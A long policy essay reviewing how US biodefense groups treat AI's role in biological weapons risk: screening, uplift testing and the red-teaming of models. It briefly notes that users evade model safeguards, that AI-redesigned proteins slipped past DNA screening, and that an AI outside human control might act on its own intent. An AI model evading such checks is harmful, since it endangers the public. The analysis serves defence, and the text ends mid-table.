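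In September 2025, CSR published an initial analysis of biodefense in the president's 2026 budget request. The CSIS working group that published its recommendations in 2026 still listed reversing the decline of American biodefense among its aims. That decline is a problem for the obsolescence argument, since a defense that lapses after each crisis gives an adversary a reason to wait. Participants in the 2019 workshop had already seen several government-funded factories for emergency vaccines and drugs close or pass to foreign owners. They called the problem a "second valley of death," meaning that a facility can survive its difficult start and still fail for lack of steady business.

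### Where AI comes in

The workshop report and the 2021 article both present AI mainly as a tool for defense. Parthemore and Weber say that machine learning makes early warning realistic because it can sort through large amounts of genetic data. Many workshop participants were excited about using AI to develop medical countermeasures, especially drugs that work against many viruses or bacteria at once. Others mentioned using it to tell a natural outbreak from an attack. All these uses need data, and participants wanted the United States to lead the world in sharing it, with companies contributing what they could without revealing trade secrets.

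AI may help least with the steps that take longest. Scientists had a COVID-19 vaccine candidate in about a month, and most of the remaining time went to testing and approval. Better design software could shorten the first month and might produce candidates that fail less often, but it can't run a clinical trial or build a factory. The workshop participants discussed these steps at length and wanted facilities for testing candidate drugs, regulators who would accept new methods, and production capacity that the government could call on in an emergency.

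The organizers also warned that biotechnology combined with AI and other technologies could create risks "that we have not encountered before," and they recommended that the next workshop look separately at the help and the harm. Participants noted that automation lets less skilled people work more effectively, which raises the concern that making a weapon would take less expertise. They were somewhat reassured that scientists could edit genes but often did not know which changes would have a given effect, and that the technology for delivering a weapon might not improve as fast as the technology for making one. Biological design tools have since begun to reduce that gap in knowledge, but they do little to improve delivery.

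AI can also undermine the surveillance that CSR relies on. *Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, the research arm of the Pentagon's National Defense University, warns that software able to recognize anomalies could also help an adversary hide them, and that tampering with health data could conceal an outbreak. Early warning is still useful, but a network with several independent sources, such as hospitals, wastewater and laboratories abroad, is safer than one that depends on a single stream of data and a single model.

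CSR's more recent work on AI goes beyond biology. Its Converging Risks Lab joined the Future of Life Institute in a project on national security and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship*, MyCVCreator's repost of the call for fellows, warns that AI may be advancing faster than policymakers can adapt and stresses keeping humans in control. Applications were open in October 2025. That month, in the newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025), CSR reported a Berlin meeting on early warning with a German military research institute, the budget analysis, and an event on biomanufacturing with a new House of Representatives caucus. None of these entries mentions AI. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has been more explicit about AI, giving it its own place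 in the commission's Apollo Program for Biodefense.

### Three hard cases

Denial would probably work best against a government planning a large, recognizable attack on an army or a city. Other attackers want different things.

A state may want a biological weapon because nobody could prove it had used one. Singh and colleagues thought that a rival power, compared with terrorists, would be drawn to stealth and to the confused response that an ambiguous outbreak produces. It might keep an attack small enough to avoid retaliation, target the economy, or wear a country down over years. One participant pointed to synthetic opioids, which come mostly from abroad, kill large numbers of Americans and have provoked a fairly muted response. Parthemore and Weber aim to stop mass casualties, but a country that achieved this could still be vulnerable to a small attack that looks natural.

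Denial has one advantage here, since a vaccine works no matter who released the germ. Some workshop participants concluded that a fast response could deter attacks even with weak attribution, but others thought attribution essential against states and their proxies. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) agree with the second group in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, calling denial a cornerstone but "insufficient" by itself because a state can hide a weapons program inside ordinary research and the effects may be delayed or unclear. Experts at a workshop held by CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also wanted deterrence fitted to particular actors and kinds of attack, and thought the country would have to accept some insecurity. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center proposes "deterrence by resilience," which adds prevention and attribution to detection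 and response.

The Cold War is a mixed precedent. Parthemore and Weber say that the United States developed smallpox and anthrax vaccines partly to dissuade the Soviet Union from using those diseases as weapons, but that the Soviet Union still produced vast quantities of some agents. The vaccines may have discouraged the use of these agents, but they did not convince Moscow that its program was pointless. Most governments may never want biological weapons. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, whose 2025 article CGSR (2026) summarized for its workshop, argue that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead to new national programs. If they are right, a long period without biological attacks would be weak evidence that denial had worked.

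A terrorist who doesn't mind failing is harder still to deter. Singh and colleagues noted that such a group has nothing that can be threatened in return, which leaves defense as the only deterrent. Some participants doubted that even this would work on people who act irrationally or out of desperation. A terrorist may also be satisfied with partial failure. The anthrax letters of 2001 failed by a military planner's standard but frightened the whole country. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and failed through its own mistakes. Two years later it killed 13 people on the subway with nerve gas. Denial is worth paying for because it can limit the deaths from such an attack, but it does not deter these attackers. Chatbots are also most likely to help people like these, with little training and few resources, so the spread of AI may increase the number of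 attackers to whom CSR's argument applies least.

The claim about speed is hardest to defend for a contagious new virus. Scientists developed the first COVID-19 vaccine faster than any earlier vaccine, but about 300,000 Americans had died of the disease by the time regulators authorized it in December 2020. At a NATO panel in Lisbon in September 2025, where CSR was a partner, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international partnership that funds vaccines, presented its work toward having vaccines ready within 100 days. A fast-spreading virus can still circle the world in that time. Until a vaccine arrives, the defense depends on early detection, testing, protective equipment and keeping people apart. Parthemore and Weber's condition about political unity matters so much here because a civilian government has to persuade people to stay apart, while an army can order its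 troops to stay on base. Anthrax is an easier problem because it does not spread from person to person, and stored antibiotics and vaccines could greatly reduce the harm.

### Cost, speed and suspicion

One objection to CSR's budget is that the Pentagon would have to take billions from other programs. Parthemore answered that the amount is "small dollars for big DoD" and would build on decades of earlier investment. She noted that COVID-19 had disrupted the president, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and an aircraft carrier without anyone intending it. These points show that the threat is serious and the sum affordable. But neither she nor Weber says how much defense is enough to change an adversary's mind, so a planner could spend $7 billion a year without learning whether the goal had been reached.

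The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington nonprofit, objects to basing policy on worst-case scenarios. It wants threat assessments to consider the political, social and technical factors that affect whether anyone would develop and use these weapons. CSR can reply that most of the purchases it proposes would also help against natural epidemics, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came. But Nabi (2026), in *Biodefense Blind Spot*, argues that Washington confuses pandemics with bioweapons. Singh and colleagues had the same worry, because natural diseases are always present and tend to take over the discussion, and some defenses against them don't work against a deliberate attack. The organizers recommended limiting the next workshop to man-made threats.

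Some critics think offense will outpace defense, especially with AI, because an attacker needs only one pathogen that works, while the defender has to prepare for all of them. CSR proposes to stop preparing for pathogens one at a time. Sequencing can in principle identify a new pathogen, and a vaccine platform needs only a new genetic sequence to target it. This approach is the strongest part of the program and removes much of the attacker's advantage in choosing the pathogen. The attacker keeps an advantage in timing, since it can prepare for years in secret and the defender can't start responding until the first case is detected.

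Defensive research can also look like a weapons program. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens to make vaccines need many of the same materials and skills, and a rival government may not believe the purpose is peaceful. Governments make such accusations readily, as they did after COVID-19. Parthemore and Weber answer this problem indirectly. They want the work done with allies and through public exercises, which makes it easier to observe, and removing the nuclear threat would make a mistaken accusation less dangerous. One workshop participant suggested "mutually assured security," an understanding among rivals that all of them want to survive. None of this would satisfy a government that already distrusts the United States.

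A bigger program would also give more people access to dangerous pathogens. If the FBI was right about the sender, the 2001 anthrax letters came from someone with such access. Parthemore and Weber include stronger biosafety and biosecurity in their strategy, and a fivefold increase in funding would make both more urgent.

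## What has the Federation of American Scientists proposed on AI and biology?

Staff at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) compare biological weapons with other technologies that could kill on a huge scale, whereas CSR's leaders judge them by the logic of deterrence. The FAS approach goes back to the organization's origins. Atomic scientists founded it as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, then changed the name in 1946 and widened its purpose to preventing global catastrophes, according to FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026). Its Global Risk program now covers nuclear war, pandemics, biological attack and collision with a large near-earth object.

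Governments used to manage each weapons threat separately, through its own treaties and specialist institutions. This suited physical weapons that experts understood fairly well. But inspectors can't count copies of a software file the way they count missiles, and much of the equipment biologists need is in ordinary laboratories. So FAS has mostly advised against copying nuclear controls for biology.

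### The 2023 memos

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) announced five policy recommendations on AI and biology in *The Biorevolution is Underway* (2023). FAS had chosen the ideas through a competition and spent seven weeks developing them with their authors, most of whom were outside experts. The recommendations, collected in *Bio x AI*, are separate proposals rather than a single plan. All five build on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which directed agencies to test models for weapons-related capabilities and set standards for DNA screening. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

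Three of the memos deal with biological design tools, which had almost no oversight, and each assigns that oversight to someone different. Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed that the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security test the tools before release, at a cost of about $12 million a year. The executive order had allowed 270 days to develop such tests. Moulange and Rose thought this would be very hard, because they knew of no published test of a design tool for dangerous abilities, and because those abilities are the same ones that make the tools useful. In January 2026 FAS was still suggesting that the government create a testing program. Senator Richard Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act would create one for AI in general at the Department of Energy, but it was still a proposal in May 2026.

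Oliver Crook, a researcher at Oxford, wanted scientists to oversee themselves. Developers would complete a checklist at each stage of a project, recording the model's size, training data and intended use, and any harmful use they had noticed. A committee at their institution would review the checklist and publish its proceedings, as local biosafety committees do. Crook asked for $5 million for the National Institutes of Health to run the system. Federal rules have not moved in this direction, since the July 2026 policy on dangerous research does not regulate most purely computational work. Some protein designers have instead made voluntary commitments, and *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, by Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, builds on these with recommendations from a January 2025 meeting.

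Samuel Curtis of The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposed a federally funded computing service where developers around the world could host their tools. Scientists would keep their access, while officials could watch for misuse and cut off suspicious users. The service would also help university groups that can't afford to host their own tools securely, a problem Batalis of CSET also noticed. Curtis hoped to build on a national research computing pilot that the executive order had initiated. The pilot opened in January 2024 only to researchers based in the United States, which excluded the foreign collaborators he considered essential.

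The other two memos concern the point at which a digital design is physically made. Tessa Alexanian, a biosecurity specialist, asked the White House science office to write guidance for automated laboratories, including "cloud labs" where customers run experiments remotely. Operators would check who their customers were and what each experiment was for, and a person would have to approve any order an AI system placed for a sequence of concern. She found in 2023 that the major cloud labs did some screening but had no common standard. A paper for the FAS roundtable in June 2025 describes a similar situation, with some companies screening and others not.

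Shrestha Rath, a biosecurity researcher, wanted the people who build design tools to work with the people who screen DNA orders. Screeners mostly compare orders with known sequences, and Rath warned that AI would produce more designs that do not resemble any of them. She proposed regular meetings, tests of existing screening, and a signed certificate showing what a customer had asked the design tool to do. Federal screening rules followed in 2024, but the executive order had already called for them, so her memo probably had little effect on the decision to issue them. Her more original idea, cooperation between tool developers and screeners, made some progress among scientists. Rivera, Curtis and colleagues recommended screening that can cope with AI-designed sequences.

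FAS's web page now lists a sixth memo, in which Jennifer Clarke requests an Agriculture Department office for AI in farming. She worries about cyberattacks and bad advice to farmers, not biological weapons. She asks for $25 million a year for the office and a training program, which is larger than all the sums the other authors named.

FAS had intended the memos partly for the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). In April 2024, FAS, NTI and two university centers commented on the commission's proposals in *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024).

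### The June 2025 roundtable

On June 12, 2025, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Future of Life Institute, which funded the work, brought together more than 50 experts, including congressional staff, in Washington. FAS published its account, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks*, in January 2026.

Participants broadly agreed that AI is both giving more people access to dangerous biological capabilities and increasing what the most capable actors can do, which the staff call diffusion and amplification. The staff add that many existing safeguards assume only a few well-funded institutions have such capabilities, so they may miss newcomers, especially those who work without federal money. Some participants were more cautious, pointing out that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily write down, and that experiments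 often give different results in different places.

Federation staff claim that a lack of evidence is the "binding constraint" on reducing risk. One participant said that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and had tested models created in 2022. Measuring uplift in biology would be slow even without this delay, because a model's good answer may not lead to a working experiment. People also switch between models and connect them to other software, so a test of one model may miss what several can do together. Participants wanted steady funding for better tests, with findings published for accountability and sensitive details reported through a protected channel.

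The report is itself an example of the lag it describes, since it appeared seven months after the meeting and reprints papers that participants had received beforehand. One of those papers calls AI's help to an attacker marginal, based mainly on exercises from 2023 and early 2024.

I would qualify the claim about evidence, because the same participants said that useful risk reduction is possible now. Policymakers need good measurements to decide how strictly to restrict a particular model, but they need much less evidence to justify checking DNA orders, which would be sensible even if AI added nothing to the danger.

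The staff sort the available defenses into layers. Upstream measures govern what a model will do and who may use it. Midstream measures apply to suppliers and services, such as companies that make DNA. Downstream measures detect an outbreak and limit the damage. Participants considered measures outside the model currently the most practical, particularly DNA screening and other supply-chain checks. Batalis's list of safeguards for CSET does not rank them, so the Federation's work is more useful to an official with a limited budget.

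They also acknowledged a weakness downstream, where CSR puts most of its hopes. BioWatch, a federal program that monitors the air in American cities for biological agents, has repeatedly raised false alarms over naturally occurring microbes. After many false alarms, officials may hesitate when an alarm is real.

From the discussion, FAS staff drew five policy options, two of which clearly continue ideas from 2023.

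| Option | Who would act | Closest 2023 memo |
|---|---|---|
| A standing program of fast, repeated tests to measure uplift | Federal government | Moulange and Rose |
| Long-term funding for uplift research, including cheaper benchmarks and real-world studies | Congress | None |
| Stronger DNA screening, with risk checks on customers and orders and clear routes for reporting problems | Federal government | Rath |
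| Managed access to sensitive AI capabilities, with logging and detection of unusual use | AI developers | Curtis, in part |
| Clearer division of responsibility among agencies, and clearer guidance | Executive branch | None |

The staff offered the 2026 options "for discussion purposes" and did not claim that participants endorsed them. The options omit costs and lead agencies, which several of the 2023 proposals included. A congressional aide could turn Moulange and Rose's memo into a budget line, but would have to do much more work on any of the 2026 options. None of them follows up on Alexanian's guidance for automated laboratories.

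### Three ways to frame the danger

In one of the three papers written for the roundtable, Hamza Chaudhry of FLI examines what chatbots, protein prediction, molecular design and automated laboratories let people do. He calls AI a "force-multiplier" for both medicine and misuse. His evidence is weaker than his language, as he partly admits. In an exercise by the research organization RAND, experts found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a chatbot, and OpenAI's own test found at most a mild benefit that could have been due to chance. He therefore relies mainly on the trend in AI capabilities, and wants the government to require regular tests that would show when a model's help becomes dangerous. He also reports a proposal to license the riskiest biological AI tools, somewhat as governments control nuclear technology, but only once dangerous capabilities clearly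 exist.

Oliver Stephenson of FAS surveys the existing ways to prevent misuse of AI in biology, from export controls to limits on publication, and finds a gap in each. Export controls work on equipment that has to cross a border, but a model can be sent as a file. Users can often get around a model's safeguards, as Batalis also found, and nobody can recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Screening may miss a harmful design that resembles no known pathogen, a concern Rath raised two years earlier. Stephenson also notes that few people understand both AI and biology well, so the government would struggle to hire staff for many of these proposals.

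Yong-Bee Lim, also of FAS, asks why anyone would want to cause harm and how public stories about technology influence the answer. These stories include AI as an arms race, AI as an economic gold rush, and biology as a source of existential danger. He argues that funding rises with excitement about a new technology and falls with disappointment, which hurts dull but necessary work such as biosurveillance. He thinks intent matters as much as capability, so analysts should study military doctrine and social norms as well as machines. He is less convincing when he calls AI a value-neutral tool, because he also says that an AI system outside human control might act with an intent of its own, which a tool cannot do.

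These framings call for different research. Uplift trials measure capability, which is Chaudhry's subject, but can't show whether more people want biological weapons, which is Lim's question. All five policy options are about capability, access or coordination. Lim's question appears in the briefing papers but not in the recommendations, perhaps because it is hard to write a policy option about motives.

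### The May 2026 synthesis

FAS held similar meetings on other dangers, and more than 300 people took part in the series. The meeting on hacking, held a month after the biology roundtable, is described in *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). Lim led the final report, *Converging Risks*, which came out in May 2026 at the end of an 18-month project. The Future of Life Institute uses similar language in *AI Convergence*, where its staff argue that AI can amplify the dangers of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber technologies.

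Lim's team uses a formula common in national security, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat is intent times capability, so Lim's question applies here too. Because the terms multiply, a large cut in any one of them lowers the total risk. For example, vaccination made polio far less dangerous by leaving few people vulnerable, even though the virus still exists. The team warns against treating the formula as a real equation, because the terms affect one another and attackers adapt to defenses. The team also gives no method for assigning numbers to the terms, so the formula works as a checklist of places to intervene.

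The chapter on threats covers biology only briefly, and most of its examples are military. The team concludes that AI can speed up parts of an attacker's planning and design and lower the knowledge barrier, but that the difficulty of experiments remains significant. This is close to the more cautious view at the roundtable. The report explains more clearly why test scores mislead. Answering virology questions well does not show that a model can help someone cause harm, just as passing a law school entrance exam does not show that it can practice law. Low scores can also mislead if the model would do better with other software attached.

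The recommendations also go beyond the January options by covering institutions that use AI as well as the companies that develop it. They group biological design work with nuclear and military uses as activities that should have approval rules scaled to the risk, independent review and auditable records. These requirements would affect a university laboratory much more than a chatbot company's new access policy would.

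Lim's team also explains why experts with the same facts disagree. Some think AI is overhyped, some see a powerful but "normal" technology that will spread gradually, like electricity, and others expect systems that act on their own and may escape control. In a companion booklet, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) applied these views to cyberattacks. People who see AI as normal would expect defenses to spread over a couple of decades, while those who expect superintelligence would want drastic regulation soon. The same reasoning applies to biology. Someone who sees AI as normal can be content with DNA screening and better public health, while someone who expects far more capable systems within a few years will want controls on the models themselves.

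The team suggests asking what evidence would change the minds of any proposal's supporters, and whether that evidence will be available in time. This improves on the January report, which treated missing evidence mainly as a gap to fill. If a good trial takes two years and models change every few months, policymakers may always have to decide without current results.

### What fifty experts can establish

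A roundtable is a good way to learn which arguments people are making and which proposals officials consider workable, but it can't measure uplift. FAS staff attribute views to "several" participants or to "others" without giving numbers, so a reader can't tell whether three people or thirty raised a doubt. The organizers also chose the guests, and people who accept an invitation to discuss AI and biological risk probably take the risk more seriously than most biologists do.

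The experts in NTI's fictional-pandemic exercise reached much the same conclusion, but agreement between such meetings adds little support for it because the people who attend them read much of the same research.

Experts had already disagreed about how much AI helps people make biological weapons at a CNAS event in August 2024, which Axios covered in *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024). Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, said that producing biological weapons is "very complex," whatever information AI provides. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted people to listen to developers about the next generation of models, and said automated laboratories might reduce the need for skill. Both could be right, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was describing the work as it is now and Cicero was discussing how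 it might change.

The two sides would probably need different evidence to change their minds. A skeptic who stresses the importance of tacit knowledge would want to see beginners succeed at real laboratory work with AI's help, which takes months to test. Someone worried about the next model can cite a new benchmark score within days of the model's release. The evidence that would persuade skeptics takes longer to produce, and this, as much as a lack of money, may be why the argument at the roundtable sounded so much like the one a year before.

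Disagreement also shaped the list of options, which includes more testing, better screening and clearer guidance, all of which nearly everyone can accept. It omits the harder choices in the briefing papers, such as whether to license the riskiest tools or what to do about open-weight models. That is reasonable for a meeting that was not asked to vote, but it leaves Congress to settle the questions on which expert advice would help most.

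In the fall of 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published two memos with more specific proposals on testing. One recommends an independent clearinghouse to accredit AI evaluators and assign them to audits, and the other recommends published criteria for the "trusted partners" in the government's program for advanced AI. Both concern AI in general, so biologists would still have to design the tests for their own field.

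## How does the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense treat artificial intelligence?

The experts at the FAS roundtable mostly discussed how to measure what AI adds to the danger and who should have access to it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense focuses more on what the government should buy, and since July 2026 its members have included AI among the technologies they want it to fund for defense against disease. They also warn that attackers will use AI. For most of the Commission's history, its members wrote little about AI and almost nothing about it as a threat.

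### A decade of reports

The Commission began in 2014 as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, led by Joe Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, was its fiscal sponsor. The panel's first report, in October 2015, made 33 recommendations, which the members later summarized as stronger public health systems, multiyear funding, and agencies that know their responsibilities before a crisis. AI does not appear in that summary. The Commission later published reports on animal agriculture, federal budgets, diagnostic tests, critical infrastructure and smallpox, but none mainly about AI until 2026.

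The COVID-19 pandemic made the Commission more ambitious. In *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021), it proposed a program modeled on the moon landing that would spend about $10 billion a year to end the era of pandemics by 2030. After staff interviewed 66 experts and held four online roundtables, the Commission chose fifteen technology priorities, including a vaccine candidate for each family of viruses that infects people, cheap genetic sequencing, better protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. An official on the National Security Council would run the program.

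The Apollo report mentions AI or machine learning by name under only two of its fifteen priorities, both times as a defensive tool. Software that can process ordinary language would search medical bulletins, livestock reports and social media for signs of an outbreak, and machine learning would help investigators tell engineered DNA from natural DNA and trace who had made it. Commission members warned that technology was making pathogens easier to modify, but they meant biotechnology. John O'Brien, the Commission's research associate on the report, and Cassidy Nelson, whom the Commission thanked for helping with it, had already published a 2020 article on the risks of combining AI with biotechnology. The Commission cited that article six years later.

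*The Athena Agenda* (2022) made no recommendations about AI. It supplied instructions that *The Apollo Program* had mostly lacked, naming the departments that should carry out each recommendation and estimating the cost at $100 billion over ten years. By the Commission's figures, that was more than four times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money and a little over a third of the cost of the original Apollo program. The Commission also wanted Congress to require buyers of genetic material to use verified vendors.

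*The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), a rewritten version of the 2015 report, was the Commission's first report to give AI its own recommendation. By then members believed that AI, together with synthetic biology and genetic modification, had made misuse easier. They also thought that the methods scientists use to draw insights from large biological datasets could help someone develop more potent weapons. In Recommendation 10, the Commission asks the government to identify the risks of combining AI with the life sciences, develop a framework for assessing them, and write a strategy to reduce them. These are three of the report's 185 action items. The report opens with an imaginary congressional hearing on a biological attack on July 4, 2025, and the chair's long list of government failures does not mention AI.

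Asking for studies was reasonable in early 2024, when the evidence was thin. The members' larger complaint, according to Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024), was a cycle of "panic and neglect," in which officials briefly pay attention to biological threats and then move on. Lieberman contributed to the report but died before its release. Donna Shalala, a former health secretary, is now Ridge's co-chair.

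In September 2025 the Commission moved to the Atlantic Council's Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025), it had nine commissioners and kept its director, Asha George, a former Army intelligence officer and congressional staffer. Its donors included Open Philanthropy. In the same announcement, the Commission claims that the White House took up recommendations from *The Athena Agenda* in its 2025 AI Action Plan, but does not identify them. The agenda had no recommendations on AI, so the Commission probably meant the ones on DNA orders. Other organizations were asking for the same thing, so it is hard to know how much credit the Commission deserves.

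### "Pandora's Prompt"

The Commission held its public meeting on AI at the Atlantic Council on June 4, 2026. The agenda, in the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* (2026), lists eleven speakers on four panels.

Richard Johnson of OpenAI and Justin Taylor of Anthropic spoke on the opening panel, about where AI systems might help someone get from malicious intent to a weapon. The organizers asked what the companies' safety tests had revealed, how their safeguards worked, and when the government became involved. The questions were good, but both people answering them worked for the companies being discussed.

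Another panel considered how AI changes the calculations of attackers, from governments to people acting alone. Its members were John Parachini of RAND, Ryan Ritterson, formerly of the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, and Kevin Esvelt, an MIT professor who co-founded the SecureDNA Foundation. The range of attackers matters because CNAS and others have disagreed about whether AI helps small groups or states more, and a defense that works against one may do little against the other.

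The first afternoon panel covered defenses beyond DNA screening, such as access controls on powerful AI tools, security in laboratories and their supply chains, and early warning. Two of the four speakers, Jake Jordan of NTI and Sarah Carter of FAS, came from organizations that also advise Washington on AIxBio. RAND supplied speakers for both this panel and the one on attackers. The Commission was therefore hearing partly from the same circle of experts whose reports its members already read, so the meeting is weaker independent confirmation of those reports.

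The final panel covered computing hardware, cloud services and automated research tools. The organizers asked whether the government and outside evaluators can see enough of the biological risk in these systems. The speakers included Jonas Sandbrink, an early member of the UK AI Security Institute's technical staff, and Lala Qadir, who works on technology security and AI policy at Microsoft. A former government tester and a large technology company could easily disagree about how much access outsiders need. The agenda lists nobody from the university groups that build many of the biological design tools, although these groups would have to carry out some of the Commission's later proposals.

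In the week of the meeting, NSCEB (2026) reported that 69 leaders in AI and national security, including the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, had signed the open letter asking Congress for mandatory DNA screening and recordkeeping. On the day of the meeting, OpenAI published its own plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which promoted AI as a way for experts to spot threats earlier and develop countermeasures.

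### The sixteenth priority

A month later, in *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the Commission added AI to the Apollo list. Its members first warn that AI shortens work that used to take years of specialized training. They cite trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when an advanced model helped them. They also point out that no federal rule requires developers to assess biological risk before releasing a model.

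The commission's members describe the capacity to assess these risks as "a defensive technology in its own right" and say the country has invested far too little in it. This lets them include model testing in a spending program, alongside vaccines and sensors, without asking Congress to regulate AI companies. They name six areas for investment.

The most familiar of these uses is disease surveillance. Software would learn the ordinary patterns in data on people, animals, plants and the environment, and flag anything unusual. The statistical methods are well established, but the data are poor. In 2021 the Commission credited internet-based surveillance with early warning signs of COVID-19 and blamed its limits on poor access to information and the failure to combine public and private data. The Belfer Center still recommends that the government build a system to combine emergency-room reports,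 the CDC's data platform, and samples from wastewater and air. More data alone would not make the alarms reliable, and someone has to investigate each one, as cities with BioWatch have learned.

Diagnostics and medical countermeasures are further along in some respects. AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein, and RFdiffusion, which generates new protein structures, are already in use. *AI-enabled protein design*, published by the National Academy of Medicine, calls their value for making countermeasures quickly "underappreciated." The Commission also wants AI to combine the findings of many studies, choose promising lines of research and help plan a response. Chatbots can already combine findings, but with errors that an expert has to catch. Countermeasures would still have to wait for clinical trials and factories. In 2021, the Commission described a need for diagnostic tests that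 can recognize almost any pathogen, because the panels then in use covered about 25 common respiratory pathogens and missed rare or new ones. AI may help interpret such tests, but clinics also need them to be cheap and simple.

Forensics and attribution depend on the traces that a laboratory's usual genetic parts and methods can leave in what it makes. Software trained on many known designs can estimate which laboratory a new one most resembles. In 2021, Commission members thought the field had made only small strides since the anthrax letters and said that someone would first have to assemble the data. The 2026 list still includes reference databases, so that work is evidently unfinished. It also adds the task of distinguishing natural sequences from ones that AI generated or improved. Even a good match would only show a probable source, and a president would want other intelligence before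 accusing a foreign government. That may be why the 2024 Blueprint also called for a national process for deciding attribution.

Marking the output of design tools looks like the least mature idea. A watermark is a pattern that a tool hides in a design, a fingerprint is a trace that a particular tool leaves in its work, and provenance is the record of where a design came from. Investigators could use any of these to trace a suspicious sequence to its source. But developers would have to build the marks in, and few have added any safety measures. Someone could also avoid the marks by choosing a tool without them or altering an open one, and a pathogen copied from nature would have none. Marking may more realistically help honest scientists, who could show a DNA company how they arrived at a design. Rath's signed certificate, one of the 2023 FAS proposals, had the same purpose.

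The commission's members want secure testing of advanced general models, open-weight models and specialized biological models. They want secure facilities for the most sensitive tests, standard tests of biological ability, uplift trials that others can repeat, and red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from a system. Companies already do much of this with their own chatbots. Moulange and Rose pointed out in their FAS memo that tests of design tools are less advanced. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterward.

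The last area, adaptive screening, builds on the most developed practice. Companies have checked DNA orders against lists of known pathogens and toxins for more than two decades. The members cite a 2025 paper in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, who used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that most commercial screening programs missed the new versions. The Commission does not mention that the same researchers also supplied fixes that caught many more of them. Those fixes are the best evidence that screening can adapt. Members want to extend the checks to cloud laboratories and to benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. In 2024 they compared the synthesizers to 3D printers and expected them to become smaller, cheaper and easier to use. A laboratory with its own synthesizer does not need to order DNA from a company, so the check would have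 to happen in the machine or when it is sold.

Members also describe AI as a way to strengthen the other fifteen priorities. It plainly could help with vaccine candidates, genetic sequencing, outbreak forecasting and the detection of engineered DNA, which all involve large amounts of biological data. It has much less to offer for needle-free vaccines, masks and air filters, where the obstacles are materials, manufacturing and money. The Commission thinks that better information about pathogens and cleaner air in places like schools both matter.

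### A priority without a budget

The update includes no cost estimate, lead agency or proposed law. The members say that governments, industry and international partners should invest, so each can wait for the others. *The Apollo Program* gave an annual cost and put a White House official in charge, and *The Athena Agenda* assigned each task to named departments. Such details may still come, since *The Athena Agenda* followed *The Apollo Program* by fifteen months. For now, congressional staff who wanted to act on the update would have to work out how much money to request and for which department.

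The Commission asks for less on DNA orders than it did before. In 2022 it wanted Congress to require the use of verified vendors. In its 2026 list it recommends investing in screening, and although the members cite the open letter that calls for mandatory screening, they do not repeat its demand. They write that "no single intervention" can close the gaps, which is true, but a legal requirement and better software are both interventions, and only the legal requirement needs a vote on the rules.

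A more basic difficulty with adding AI as a sixteenth priority is that no agency has to follow the Commission's list. In 2024, Recommendation 11 of the Blueprint was to establish the Apollo Program for Biodefense, which the Commission had first proposed in 2021. The members thought in 2021 that the country could end pandemics by 2030, but in 2024 they thought it could do so within ten years if it carried out the plan.

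Much of the Commission's optimism about AI comes from OpenAI, which sells it. Three of the update's ten references are to OpenAI publications, and the claim that models built for biology can do certain work faster and at lower cost than any earlier method rests on the company's announcements about GPT-Rosalind. The claim may be correct, but a buyer should want an independent test of it. The Commission's proposed testing program would be a good place to run one, but members describe that program only in terms of risk. They also recommend that federal departments get access to advanced commercial models, and that the government share information about biological threats with developers, as it does with companies that defend computer networks. That exchange is one of the more practical ideas in the document, and it would cost little.

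### Panjabi's triggers

Raj Panjabi proposed a way to decide when to act, which the Commission had left out. He once led biosecurity work at the White House, and the 2024 Blueprint lists him as an ex officio member. His 2026 *Fortune* opinion article, *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, describes a night in 2023 when officials learned that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi told him to wait because his team had already agreed that the warning sign would be sustained spread between people. The team compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years and found nothing unusual.

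Panjabi wants the same discipline for AI. President Trump and several technology executives had recently signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and independent assessments, which Panjabi thinks leaves companies largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. Bill Gates had warned that AI crossed a threshold that year in its ability to help with a biological attack. Panjabi agrees, but says that no response followed because nobody had decided in advance what it should be. He proposes three triggers, each with a response.

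| Evidence to watch for | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgment | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA company or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems |
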